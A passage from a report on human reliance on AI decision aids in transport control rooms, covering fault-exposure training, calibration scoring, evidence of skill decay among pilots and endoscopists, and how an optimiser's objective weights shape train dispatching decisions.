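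Applying the average loss to transport is open to several objections. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and many used members of the public on short tasks, not trained operators who work with the same system for years. The results also varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any one control room. Most performance measures treat a needless delay and a missed conflict as equal errors if both are simply "wrong". Using the better of two measured scores as the benchmark also makes it slightly too high, because luck may have raised that score.

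The largest objection is that the right comparison depends on which alternatives are available. An air traffic service that cannot yet let software control aircraft alone has to choose between a controller with advice and one without, and the average result for that comparison favoured advice. If the software does better alone at some routine task, such as ordering trains on a quiet day, the loss from adding a person is a real argument against asking someone to approve every decision.

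In the later analysis by Berger and colleagues, a second-person rule worked better than showing people the AI's advice. This supports the basic concern, though the analysis did not cover transport operators either.

There are too few control-room studies to settle what explanations do for operators' decisions. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) examined 25 recent studies in depth. Only seven of them dealt with explainability, two with railways and one with air traffic control. Researchers seldom measured trust rigorously, and Mancuso and colleagues classed only 11 of the studies as user-centred assessments of a system. A railway that wants to know whether an explanation helps its dispatchers will have to test it on them, with a mix of right and wrong recommendations.

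## Training with simulated faults and feedback

A good system makes so few errors that a dispatcher may use it for months before seeing one, and the first may come on a difficult evening when no colleague is free to help. Fault exposure lets dispatchers see their first error in training instead, because an instructor with a simulator can decide in advance which recommendations will be wrong.

### What ordinary use can teach

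Suppose a dispatcher has received $n$ recommendations and seen no error. If the system is wrong with probability $e$ each time, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-e)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the value of $e$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05, \qquad e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 correct recommendations, the dispatcher can rule out only error rates above 1 per cent. The same rule gives the earlier figure of about 270 correct recommendations for an error rate of 1.1 per cent.

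A dispatcher who sees ten recommendations a shift needs 30 shifts to see 300, and most of those will come from ordinary traffic. If one in 50 comes during serious disruption, the dispatcher will have seen only six from such conditions. The upper bound on the error rate during disruption is then 39 per cent (the 3/n shortcut would give 50 per cent, but it is too rough for so small a number).

If the dispatcher notices only half of the errors, the bound after 300 recommendations doubles to 2 per cent.

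Operators also get misleading evidence from the advice they reject. Suppose 15 of the 300 recommendations are wrong, and a cautious dispatcher rejects all 15 along with 15 good ones. The dispatcher's own plan works well enough each time, so all 30 rejections seem correct. The dispatcher concludes that the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, twice the true rate, and nothing in daily work will correct this estimate.

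Dispatchers who use the same software can also have different reasons to trust it, because some encounter more errors than others by chance. If a system is wrong 1 per cent of the time, about 37 per cent of dispatchers will encounter no errors in their first 100 recommendations, while 8 per cent will encounter three or more. A simulator can show all of them the same errors. It can also run the plan that a trainee rejected and show what would have happened.

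### Fault exposure in a simulated spacecraft

Psychologists in Berlin tested fault exposure with AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system keeps the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a failed sensor. A software assistant then raises an alarm, names the fault and lists the steps for dealing with it. Participants can check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which shows its reading for ten seconds. Checking takes time away from two other small tasks they have to do at the same time. The researchers record the clicks to see what each participant checked.

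*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes the group's first experiment of this kind. The researchers told all participants that the assistant might fail, but only some saw it give false diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, but they did not check more than the others while the assistant was silent.

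Better checking did not clearly lead to fewer errors. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), five of the 24 participants (21 per cent) later followed a false diagnosis. With two groups of 12, the difference would have been statistically significant only if all five had been in the same group, so an experiment of this size could hardly show whether exposure prevents the error.

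Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tested the opposite failure, in which the assistant misses a fault. They trained another 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following the procedure. They again told all the students that the assistant could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the assistant also failed to report two of the ten faults in training. After each 20-minute training unit, the experimenter told these students how well they had detected faults, to make sure they noticed both failures.

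In the test that followed, the assistant handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 per cent did not notice the missed fault before a reading left its permitted range, compared with 18 per cent of those who had met missed faults in training. When the assistant missed another fault later in the same test, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent. The warned group had learned from one missed fault in the test what the others had already learned in training. The benefit of exposure was that students met their first missed fault in training, which matters greatly if missing one at work could leave two trains facing each other on a single track.

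The lesson did not carry over to another kind of fault. At the end of the test, the assistant gave a false diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students followed it, in almost equal numbers from both groups. The students who caught the error had checked the earlier diagnoses more thoroughly, looking at 89 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 per cent among those who followed it. Encountering missed faults in training had not changed how thoroughly students checked.

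A tool that sometimes fails to detect a conflict between trains may still propose good solutions to the conflicts it detects, so a dispatcher who has seen it make only that kind of error has little reason to doubt its proposals.

### Does the effect last?

Manzey and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 88 engineering students in four groups of 22. Half the students received a false diagnosis at the start of the working session. All then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a false one. The table shows how many students followed that final false diagnosis.

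| Correct diagnoses before the final false one | No earlier false diagnosis | One earlier false diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

People usually cite the overall difference in favour of fault exposure. It is statistically significant in the analysis by Manzey and colleagues (p < 0.03), but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of about 0.05. Nearly all of the difference also comes from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, three students without the earlier experience followed the false diagnosis, compared with two who had it. The protection may fade as good advice accumulates, or the pattern may be due to chance, and 11 errors are too few to tell.

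The effect on checking is better established. In the two long groups, students who had seen an early false diagnosis looked at 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent for the others. The gap lasted through all four half-hour blocks. The students did not differ detectably in the time they spent on verification.

The students' trust in the assistant fell sharply after the early false diagnosis and took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its earlier level. Their checking stayed thorough even as their trust recovered. Instructors would want this combination, although two hours in a laboratory is a short time to observe it.

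A later experiment trained 45 participants for three and a half hours each with an assistant that either was fully reliable, sometimes gave false diagnoses, or sometimes missed faults. A week later, they all worked for three hours with an assistant that made both kinds of error. Those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to follow false diagnoses, as in the Berlin study. Differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the session. Perhaps an assistant that misses some faults but always diagnoses the others correctly teaches people to believe it whenever it gives a diagnosis. If so, training on one kind of assistant error could leave operators more vulnerable to another.

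Checking is easy in AutoCAMS, where two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses. A dispatcher given a recommendation as the best of 214 billion combinations has no such readings to look up. Exposure to faults may make people more willing to check, but training also has to teach them which checks are possible and what each can reveal. The students in Berlin also had only a few hours to get used to the assistant, whereas operators have years.

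### Looking without seeing

Of the 11 students who accepted the final false diagnosis, five did so even though they had opened every display they needed. The other six had skipped a necessary check.

Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided and asked what the readings had been. Four of the five students who followed the assistant's wrong diagnosis could not answer correctly. Three of them reported that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the diagnosis implied, but it was much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the assistant but followed it anyway and could not explain why. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

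An earlier experiment in the same paper also suggests this. Eighteen students followed a false diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened all the necessary displays. The students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on each reading once the readings contradicted the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the diagnosis was correct.

Instructors who relied on a simulator log, or even an eye tracker, would therefore pass some trainees who absorbed none of the information. They can easily do better by freezing the screen after a decision and asking when the express last reported its position, or by having trainees say the critical value aloud before they accept a recommendation. The experiments used such questions only to diagnose errors, so it is a reasonable guess, not a finding, that asking them regularly would reduce errors.

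### Warnings, confidence ratings and answering first

The results for students who only heard a warning show that a general briefing achieves little. Telling people that "the system can fail" gives them nothing in particular to look for. By contrast, a dispatcher who learns that the software has never been given data from a line under a snow speed limit knows to be suspicious of its recommendations when such a limit is in force. The Berlin experiments did not test specific briefings like this, but an organisation will need them because no simulator programme is long enough to include every limit.

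*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Manzey and Raja Parasuraman, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. This conflicts with the later experiment partly because of the word "prevent". Exposure to an early fault reduced the error in that experiment, but two of the 44 students who had this exposure still followed the false diagnosis. Also, "simple practice" with a system that keeps working is what makes people complacent in the first place. Still, the review's conclusion is a good reason not to rely on training alone to protect against a dangerous recommendation.

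Calibration feedback shows trainees how well their confidence matches the results. For each recommendation, the trainee states the probability that it is right, and the instructor reveals whether it was. Suppose a trainee says "90 per cent" for 20 recommendations, and only 14 are right. If the 90 per cent were accurate, 14 or fewer would be right about one time in 100.

The instructor can then break the result down. Perhaps 11 of the 12 recommendations in ordinary traffic were right, but only 3 of the 8 during disruption. "Trust it less" would be bad advice for this trainee, who is already about right on ordinary days. The Brier score expresses the difference in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability $f_i$ and the result $o_i$, which is 1 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong:

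$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better. This trainee scores 0.25 by saying "90 per cent" every time, the same score anyone would get by saying "50 per cent" every time. Saying "92 per cent" in ordinary traffic and "38 per cent" in disruption would have given the trainee a score of 0.14.

Trainees can learn from feedback how an assistant fails only if it makes errors during training. In the Berlin study of missed faults, the students who had only heard the warning also got feedback after every training unit, but the assistant made no errors in their training for them to learn from.

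Trainees can also practise committing to an answer before they see the advice, the form of cognitive forcing that reduced over-reliance in the experiment on replacing ingredients. The usual objection, that this takes too long, matters less in training because the instructor can pause the exercise. The first answers show how accurate the trainee is alone, which is part of what is needed to judge a disagreement with the AI. Comparing them with the final answers shows whether the advice changed the trainee's mind for better or worse. The risk is that people defend an answer once they have given it. Berger and colleagues found that people already tend to keep their own answer when an AI disagrees, and practice in committing first could strengthen that tendency. Instructors will notice this only if they track the good advice that trainees reject.

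### One session for a train dispatcher

Trainers can build a whole session around the junction from the earlier example. The cases below illustrate how, but they have not been tested as a course. They vary in whether the advice looks right and whether it is right, because trainees who see only strange-looking errors will learn to assume that any strange-looking advice is wrong.

A correct recommendation can be surprising. For example, software that usually holds a regional train for an express might instead propose holding the express for 2 minutes. This is the better plan if the regional train is standing at a platform that a second express needs, and holding it there for 5 minutes would make the second express wait 3 minutes outside the station. If each minute of express delay has a weight of 3, the usual plan causes 14 weighted minutes of delay (5 for the regional train and 9 for the second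 express), while the recommended plan causes 6. A trainee who considers only the first two trains will compare 6 with 5 and reject the recommendation. The trainee can discover the additional delay by following each plan forward by one more train.

One simulated fault is a stale input. At 8:07, the software recommends holding the regional train because the express appears to be about to arrive. However, the on-screen position of the express dates from 8:01, and a signaller has just phoned to say that the express is stuck at the previous station with a faulty door. The recommendation follows logically from the data, but the data are out of date, so the regional train should go.

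**A case outside the operational domain.** Snow has led to an 80 km/h limit on the whole line, and the software's written operating conditions exclude general speed restrictions. The software proposes sending the regional train onto the single track and predicts that the train will clear it in 6 minutes. Nothing on the screen looks unusual. The trainee should remember this exclusion, disregard the forecast and keep the train at its platform until someone can estimate the running time, because recalling the train after it leaves would be difficult.

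In one exercise, the software makes a plausible but wrong proposal. It recommends holding the regional train, as it does most days, and the data are current and the weather is fine. But the plan depends on a train at the next station leaving on time, and the station display shows that train running 6 minutes late. The express's platform would still be occupied, so the express would have to stop on the single track, where it would block a train coming the other way. Trainees can find the error by tracing what would happen if the plan went ahead, the same method that confirmed the surprising advice about the second express.

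The snow case needs a grading rule before the session starts. The regional train might well have cleared the single track in time, so a trainee who accepted the recommendation could get a good result by luck. The instructor should grade the decision on what the trainee could have known, even if the simulation ends well.

These four cases also leave out the software staying silent about a problem, the fault that misled most of the warned students in Berlin. Because exposure to one kind of fault prepares people so poorly for another, the session needs a period in which two trains are heading for the same platform and the software proposes nothing.

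### Scoring the session

Suppose the full session contains 40 recommendations, 30 right and 10 wrong. The table compares three trainees, counting the harm from rejecting right advice as 1 and from accepting wrong advice as 10, as in the earlier examples. The last column assumes that trainees behave the same way at work, where the system is wrong in only 1 per cent of cases.

| Trainee | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Overall acceptance | Harm in the session | Harm per 1,000 recommendations at work |
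|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 24 of 30 | 4 of 10 | 75% | 66 | 258 |
| Ben | 29 of 30 | 9 of 10 | 75% | 11 | 43 |
| Cleo | 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 100% | 100 | 100 |

Ana and Ben have the same acceptance rate, and it equals the share of recommendations that were right. But Ben caught nine of the ten errors, while Ana missed six and also rejected six good recommendations. An instructor who saw only the acceptance rate might call both perfectly calibrated.

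Cleo accepts every recommendation and has the worst score in the session. At work, though, where 990 of every 1,000 recommendations are right, Ana does more harm than Cleo if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Ana rejects 198 right recommendations and catches 4 of the 10 wrong ones. To do less harm than Cleo while still catching 4 errors, she would have to reject less than about 0.4 per cent of the right advice, and she rejects 20 per cent. If accepting wrong advice were 100 times as harmful as rejecting right advice, Ana would again do better than Cleo, with a harm score of 798 against 1,000. An instructor therefore needs to know the system's real error rate and how much harm each mistake does on that railway before combining the scores for right and wrong advice.

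Ten wrong recommendations are also too few for a precise grade. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, a trainee who catches all ten could still miss up to 26 per cent of similar errors. The breakdown by type of fault is more useful than the total. If Ana's six misses include every stale input, the instructor knows she should practise spotting stale inputs next.

### How many faults to simulate

Too many simulated faults may teach operators to distrust the system, while too few may make them complacent. Copying the real error rate does not solve this problem. If a system is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a session of 40 recommendations has a 67 per cent chance of containing no errors.

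A session with 10 errors in 40 recommendations has the opposite fault. In the Beta model with its illustrative weights, it would leave a newcomer's trust at 0.34, far too low for a system that is right 99 per cent of the time. Drnec and colleagues report that most people keep using automation, and benefit from it, if its errors are predictable and occur no more than about 30 per cent of the time. They also cite work on alarms in which people spent too much time monitoring once fewer than 75 per cent of the alarms were true, and the recommendations in this session would be right exactly 75 per cent of the time.

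The fault-exposure experiments suggest that lasting distrust is the smaller danger. Trust recovered within two hours in one experiment, and differences in trust disappeared during a test a week after training in the other. A single false diagnosis also kept students checking thoroughly for two hours. A few well-chosen faults may therefore be enough, and spreading them over several sessions seems wiser than presenting ten in one afternoon. However, participants had to keep working with the assistant, whereas an operator who loses trust in a real system may stop consulting it.

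It would help to separate fault drills from long ordinary runs. In a drill, the instructor tells trainees that a quarter of the advice will be wrong, compared with 1 per cent at work. In an ordinary run, faults are rare and come without warning. Afterwards, the instructor can ask trainees how often they expect the system to be wrong at work. Anyone who answers "about a quarter" has mistaken the drill's fault rate for the real one.

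Faults in service seldom occur one at a time. van Paassen (2024) gives the example of MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. The instrument failures that triggered it also caused many alarms and false readings, so the pilots were already busy with those when MCAS began to behave incorrectly. In the dispatcher's session, the stale position should therefore come with two ringing telephones and a second display that conflicts with the first.

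van Paassen argues for simulator training on failures that nobody foresaw, because those are what operators are there to handle. The aim is right, but the Berlin results show how hard it will be to achieve. If students who have met missed faults do not even become more careful about false diagnoses from the same assistant, preparing people for a failure that no instructor has imagined will take more than a list of known ones. Varying the faults from session to session is the obvious thing to try.

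### Proposals for pilots and controllers

Two recent aviation papers propose training along these lines. Neither reports a trial of it.

In *Training Challenges in Human – Artificial Intelligence (AI) Teaming in Aviation*, Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026) propose adding skills for working with AI to the competency-based programmes airlines already use. Their most distinctive idea is to treat confusion as a condition that an instructor can observe and assess rather than a personal failing. Pilots would fly scenarios in which the AI behaves ambiguously and there is no clear right answer. They would practise saying that they are unsure, describing how the output differs from what they expected, and challenging the output in a structured way. The debriefing would cover how the crew coped as well as what went wrong.

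Such scenarios give pilots practice in handling confusion when there is no known right answer, which the dispatcher's session does not. Without a known answer, however, an instructor cannot use them to test whether pilots accept right advice and reject wrong advice. A crew could become fluent at voicing doubt and still doubt the wrong recommendations, so a programme that uses these scenarios will also need scored cases.

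Kirwan, a human-factors specialist at the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, argues in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) that crews need to see an AI system working in realistic simulations to build trust in it. They also need to see it fail or become unavailable so that they can practise recovering. The paper lists 165 requirements for such systems, 18 of them on competencies and training.

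Design teams have applied the requirements to three prototypes and found the requirements useful. They did not test the training, because the training requirements apply once a design is stable and these prototypes were at an earlier stage. Pilots and controllers who tried the prototypes in simulation said they would want specialised training.

The scoring has to fit the tool. One of the prototypes, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, suggests the order in which aircraft should use a single runway and puts a new order into effect if the tower controller does nothing for a short time. A controller who is looking elsewhere can therefore accept the advice without noticing it, so an instructor must count silence as acceptance and find out afterwards whether the controller noticed the change.

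Kirwan is wary of expecting too much from training. If designers bring in human-factors advice too late, training is the only thing left to adjust, and Kirwan considers it a poor way to deal with bad design. Kirwan also argues that complacency is not easy to remove through training, and that nobody can yet predict which designs will produce it. Kirwan therefore suggests simulations that last for months, so that people and AI systems work together long enough to develop habits. Such simulations could also measure how long exposure to faults protects an operator, which a three-hour test after one week cannot do.

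## Keeping the skill to work without the system

A dispatcher who notices that the express train's reported position is six minutes old knows not to trust the recommendation, but still has to decide which train goes first. Operators who reject a recommendation need to produce another workable plan, and exposing them to system faults in training does not teach them how.

Ben, the best trainee in the scored session, rejected 9 of 10 wrong recommendations and 1 of 30 right ones. At those rates, with a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, he would reject about 77 of every 1,000 recommendations, including about 32 that were right. If his own plans work 90 per cent of the time, replacing those 77 recommendations gives 69 good plans, compared with 32 if he had accepted them. If his plans work only 40 per cent of the time, he gets 31, about the same as if he had accepted everything. If all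 mistakes count equally, rejecting advice helps only when the operator's own plans succeed more often than the advice they replace.

### Losing a skill and never having it

An employer needs a record of how well each operator could once work without the system, because a single test cannot distinguish a lost skill from one never learned. Suppose the software fails one evening and two dispatchers struggle equally. One decided the order of trains by hand for 15 years before the software arrived, and needs practice. The other has always had the software, and needs the course that the first took long ago.

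It also matters which skill an operator lacks. Manual skill is the ability to work the controls, for example to hold an aircraft at its altitude. Assessing a situation means knowing where everything is, what should happen next and which instruments not to trust. A dispatcher who accepts recommendations all day still practises the manual skill by setting routes, but gets little practice at assessing the situation because the software does most of that work.

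### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested both kinds of skill in 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. Each pilot spent about five hours in a Boeing 747 simulator with a copilot who carried out orders but offered no advice.

The pilots' manual flying was mostly sound. They flew an arrival without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. They missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds and 5 of 48 altitudes, compared with 4 speeds and 1 altitude when the automation flew. The difference was not statistically significant. Yet only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying this way.

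The pilots did worse at navigating without the flight management computer, when they had to follow radio beacons and keep track of their own progress. Fifteen could tune a beacon and 15 could fly to it, so they still knew how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged the missed approach point, where a pilot who still cannot see the runway must abandon the landing. Six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no significant navigation error.

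The researchers also introduced instrument faults and disabled the usual warnings for them. When the altimeter in front of the pilot began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. Five did not check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude, as did seven who apparently did check. When a blocked sensor made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 pilots set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times. Nearly all these pilots were suspicious, as an instructor would want, but many didn't know how to act on their suspicion.

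Casner and colleagues conclude that cognitive skills fade faster than manual ones, but they inferred this decline, because they tested each pilot only once. All 16 pilots remembered considerable training in beacon navigation, so weak performance there more likely reflects lost skill. Only 13 remembered considerable training in handling puzzling instrument readings, so some of the other three may never have learned to deal with them. Diagnosing a blocked sensor may also be inherently harder than holding an altitude.

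A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer provides better evidence of forgetting. They trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly. But those pilots had stopped flying completely, while airline pilots watch the automation do the work and could in principle keep their skills by following along.

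To see whether they do, the researchers asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. With 16 people, the true correlation could be from about 0.09 to 0.83. The researchers suggest that years of inattention may have worn down these pilots' skills, but they may just have been less attentive that day.

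### Endoscopists before and after AI

Unlike the pilot study, medical research includes a comparison with measurements taken before the software arrived. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports direct evidence of deskilling from only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

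Endoscopists search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the video, and used it on some days but not others. In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so if the software caused the fall, it weakened a skill they already had.

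It is uncertain whether AI caused the decline. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing a different mix of patients. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no record of how long doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, which would be expected if those initial rates were partly due to chance.

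The results with the software switched on add to the doubt. In the second period, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a smaller share than without it in the first period. The difference was not statistically significant, but trials of such software generally show a gain. Either the loss of skill offset the software's benefit, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

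*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study covered 5,013 examinations by 13 endoscopists before they had similar software, while they used it and after it was taken away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had the software and 27.2 per cent after it was taken away. The confidence interval allows for a fall to about 23 per cent, so the study could have missed a moderate loss.

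Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the software is gone. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing measurable from the software, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

### Why an assistant might erode skill

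Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) propose in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that AI assistants reduce their users' practice in the skills that fade fastest. People lose skills they don't use, as Bainbridge argued, and mental skills fade faster than physical ones. An AI assistant does the mental parts of the job, recognising patterns and weighing outcomes, so its user practises them less. Skill loss differs from automation bias because switching off the assistant stops people from following its errors but does not bring back a skill they have lost.

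They also expect experts not to notice their skills fading. A surgeon who stops operating for a year knows they are out of practice, but one who operates daily with an AI assistant sees good results and may credit their own skill. For learners, good results can hide how little they have learned. They may also believe they have considered every possibility when they have considered only those the assistant offered. At the junction, a dispatcher might be able to compare the plans on the list but never have had to think of another.

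Macnamara and colleagues make an argument and report no new measurements. Their paper describes Casner's pilots as showing major declines, which a single test cannot establish. They imagine learners randomly assigned to train with or without an assistant and then tested without it. They expect the assisted group to do better in training but worse in the test.

The detection rate of the seven less experienced Norwegian endoscopists rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software. When they worked without it again, some 17 months after the first measurement, their rate was about the same as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. The software had improved their results without a detectable lasting gain in skill. But no similar group worked without it throughout, so it is unclear whether the seven would have learned more that way. Three of them also did 25 or fewer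 examinations in the last phase.

### Drivers who stop driving

Rail researchers expect similar problems for train drivers. The *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), written for the Europe's Rail research programme, examines trains that accelerate, brake and stop at stations automatically while a driver watches from the cab. These drivers get even less practice than a dispatcher who approves each plan.

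The researchers listed what drivers now do on Sweden's Iron Ore Line, then used published research to work out what automation would change. Drivers would make fewer decisions, but a larger share of those left would be about safety, especially when to take over. The skills at risk include controlling speed and knowing the route. In autumn, for example, crushed leaves make the rails slippery, and drivers compensate by braking earlier. A driver who has watched the automation do this for three years may have to take over when the rails are slippery.

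Operators can also lose the skill of supervising automation. This can happen if a railway trains drivers mainly for automatic operation but has few trains equipped for it, so they mostly drive by hand.

All this is a forecast, and Dressler and colleagues say it still needs validation through expert workshops or field observation. Their report also covers a Dutch simulation in which seven drivers rated their workload. The ratings stayed fairly stable with automation, although earlier research had suggested that drivers would have too little to do. But the sessions were short, and nobody tested whether the drivers' skills had changed.

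### What practice costs

**Minimum hours.** Procter and Rouncefield report that air traffic controllers in the UK must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their validation, the authorisation to work a particular sector. They give no evidence that 14 is the right number. Giving everyone enough hours takes staff time, and takes more if software takes over much of the work.

Hours also measure attendance rather than practice, since a controller could spend all 14 accepting recommendations. Casner's group similarly doubt that pilots keep their instrument scanning sharp when they fly by hand but still follow the flight director, a display that shows them which way to steer. A useful minimum would therefore count only hours in which the controller decides what to do.

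If a dispatcher works 15 shifts a month and makes ten decisions on each, switching off the AI software for three of those shifts gives 30 decisions' practice without it. If the software's advice saves an average of 3 minutes of delay per decision, this practice adds 90 minutes of delay a month. If one decision in 50 comes during serious disruption, the dispatcher will practise on one of those only about every seven weeks.

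The Polish results suggest that practice without the system may not be enough. After the software was introduced, doctors did about 47 per cent of examinations without it, a far larger share than any railway would schedule as practice. If the software caused the fall in detection, this unaided work did not prevent it. Perhaps doctors search less carefully without the software when they expect to have it back soon. If so, operators need feedback on what they miss during shifts without the system.

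A simulator avoids the delays and can supply as much disruption as the instructor wants, but it requires equipment and time away from work. Casner's group cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain cognitive flying skills. But the pilots in their study who had practised with puzzling instruments in recurrent training did no better than the rest, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures. Asking dispatchers to choose a plan before they see the software's takes even fewer resources. At 50 seconds a plan, it takes about 8 minutes a shift and covers all 150 decisions. This could plausibly preserve planning skill, but the experiments on answering first measured reliance on advice, not skill retention.

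**Rotation.** Operators can alternate between supervising software and doing the work themselves. Procter and Rouncefield write that rotation and continued hands-on controlling "may help", but cite no trial. Rotation requires enough hands-on posts for everyone, and people must stay qualified for both roles. But it would address both of the rail researchers' worries, since drivers would keep practising both with and without the automation.

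**Teaching novices first.** The main reason to teach novices to work without the system before they use it is the finding that well-learned manual skills last. Casner's group found that pilots' manual flying held up well, but warn that this may not be true of pilots who learn less of it to begin with. Cognitive skills, however, faded in the 1971 experiment even after thorough training, so novices taught this way would still need regular practice.

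Making novices wait for the software also withholds it from the people it helps most. In Norway, less experienced doctors found a polyp in about 8 more of every 100 examinations when they had the software, while experienced doctors gained nothing. Pedersen and colleagues therefore recommend giving trainees priority. That makes sense where the software will nearly always be available and a missed polyp is the main concern. But a dispatcher who will one day have to run the junction without the software should learn to do so before using it. The railway can limit the resulting delays by teaching most of the skill in a simulator, where poor plans don't hold up real trains.

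## When the system's objective conflicts with the operator's judgement

A dispatcher who can still run the junction by hand will sometimes find nothing wrong with a recommendation but still want to do something else. The software or the dispatcher may have made a mistake. Or the software may be minimising something the dispatcher does not think worth minimising, in which case checking the data will not resolve the disagreement.

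### An express and a freight train

An express and a freight train are approaching the junction, and one has to wait. Holding the express costs it 3 minutes. Holding the freight train costs it 12, because a heavy train is slow to stop and slower to get moving again. The software's objective function counts each minute of express delay five times and each minute of freight delay once, so the plans cost

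$$\text{hold the express: } 5 \times 3 = 15, \qquad \text{hold the freight train: } 1 \times 12 = 12,$$

and the software recommends holding the freight train. If the express had a weight of 3, the costs would be 9 and 12, and the software would recommend holding the express, although nothing on the railway had changed. With weights $w_E$ and $w_F$, it holds the freight train whenever $3w_E > 12w_F$, that is, whenever one minute of the express's time counts for more than four of the freight train's.

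The decision depends on somebody's choice of 5 rather than 3. That number might reflect how many people are on the express, what the railway pays in compensation for late trains, or a past discussion whose reasoning nobody remembers.

The software uses an objective function to rank the plans that satisfy its constraints. One constraint at the junction is that two trains cannot occupy the same section of track. Another should be the freight crew's legal working hours. Suppose the crew must stop work by 16:40 and will reach the yard at 16:32 if nothing delays them. A 12-minute hold would delay their arrival until 16:44, past the legal limit. If the model includes the limit, the software rejects this plan and holds the express instead, even though that plan has a worse score, 15 rather than 12. If the model omits the limit, the software still recommends holding the freight train, and the screen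 shows the same score of 12 as it would for a crew that had just started its shift.

A modeller could instead add a penalty for working late, say half a point per minute. Holding the freight train would then score 12 + 4 × 0.5 = 14, still less than 15, and the software would choose an illegal plan to save one weighted minute. Legal limits should therefore be constraints. Softer limits, such as a preference for not changing platforms, work better as penalties, because on a bad evening every possible plan may break at least one of them. If they were all constraints, the software would then have no plan to offer.

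Measuring delay in weighted minutes also counts every minute as equally harmful. A freight train that arrives 12 minutes late may cause no harm if its yard is full until the evening, while passengers on an express that is 3 minutes late may miss the last connection and wait until morning. A modeller can add a penalty for missed connections, but somebody has to decide how large it should be.

### Four kinds of disagreement

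| Disagreement | At the junction | Who should resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Different values | The dispatcher thinks freight delay should count for more | Management |
| A missing constraint | The hold would take the freight crew past its legal hours | The modeller, once the dispatcher has overridden the plan |
| A wrong prediction | The hold would cost the freight train 20 minutes, not 12 | The operator with fresher information |
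| A better solution that the operator had not considered | The software proposes slowing the freight train early, which costs it only 5 minutes | Training |

Management should set the weights, because they determine whose customers wait. If dispatchers used their own weights, freight trains would run on time on one shift and late on the next. A dispatcher who thinks freight deserves a weight of 2 should argue for it but normally follow the official weights in the meantime. The formula for how often the system is right in a disagreement doesn't apply here, because it assumes that both sides agree on what a right answer is.

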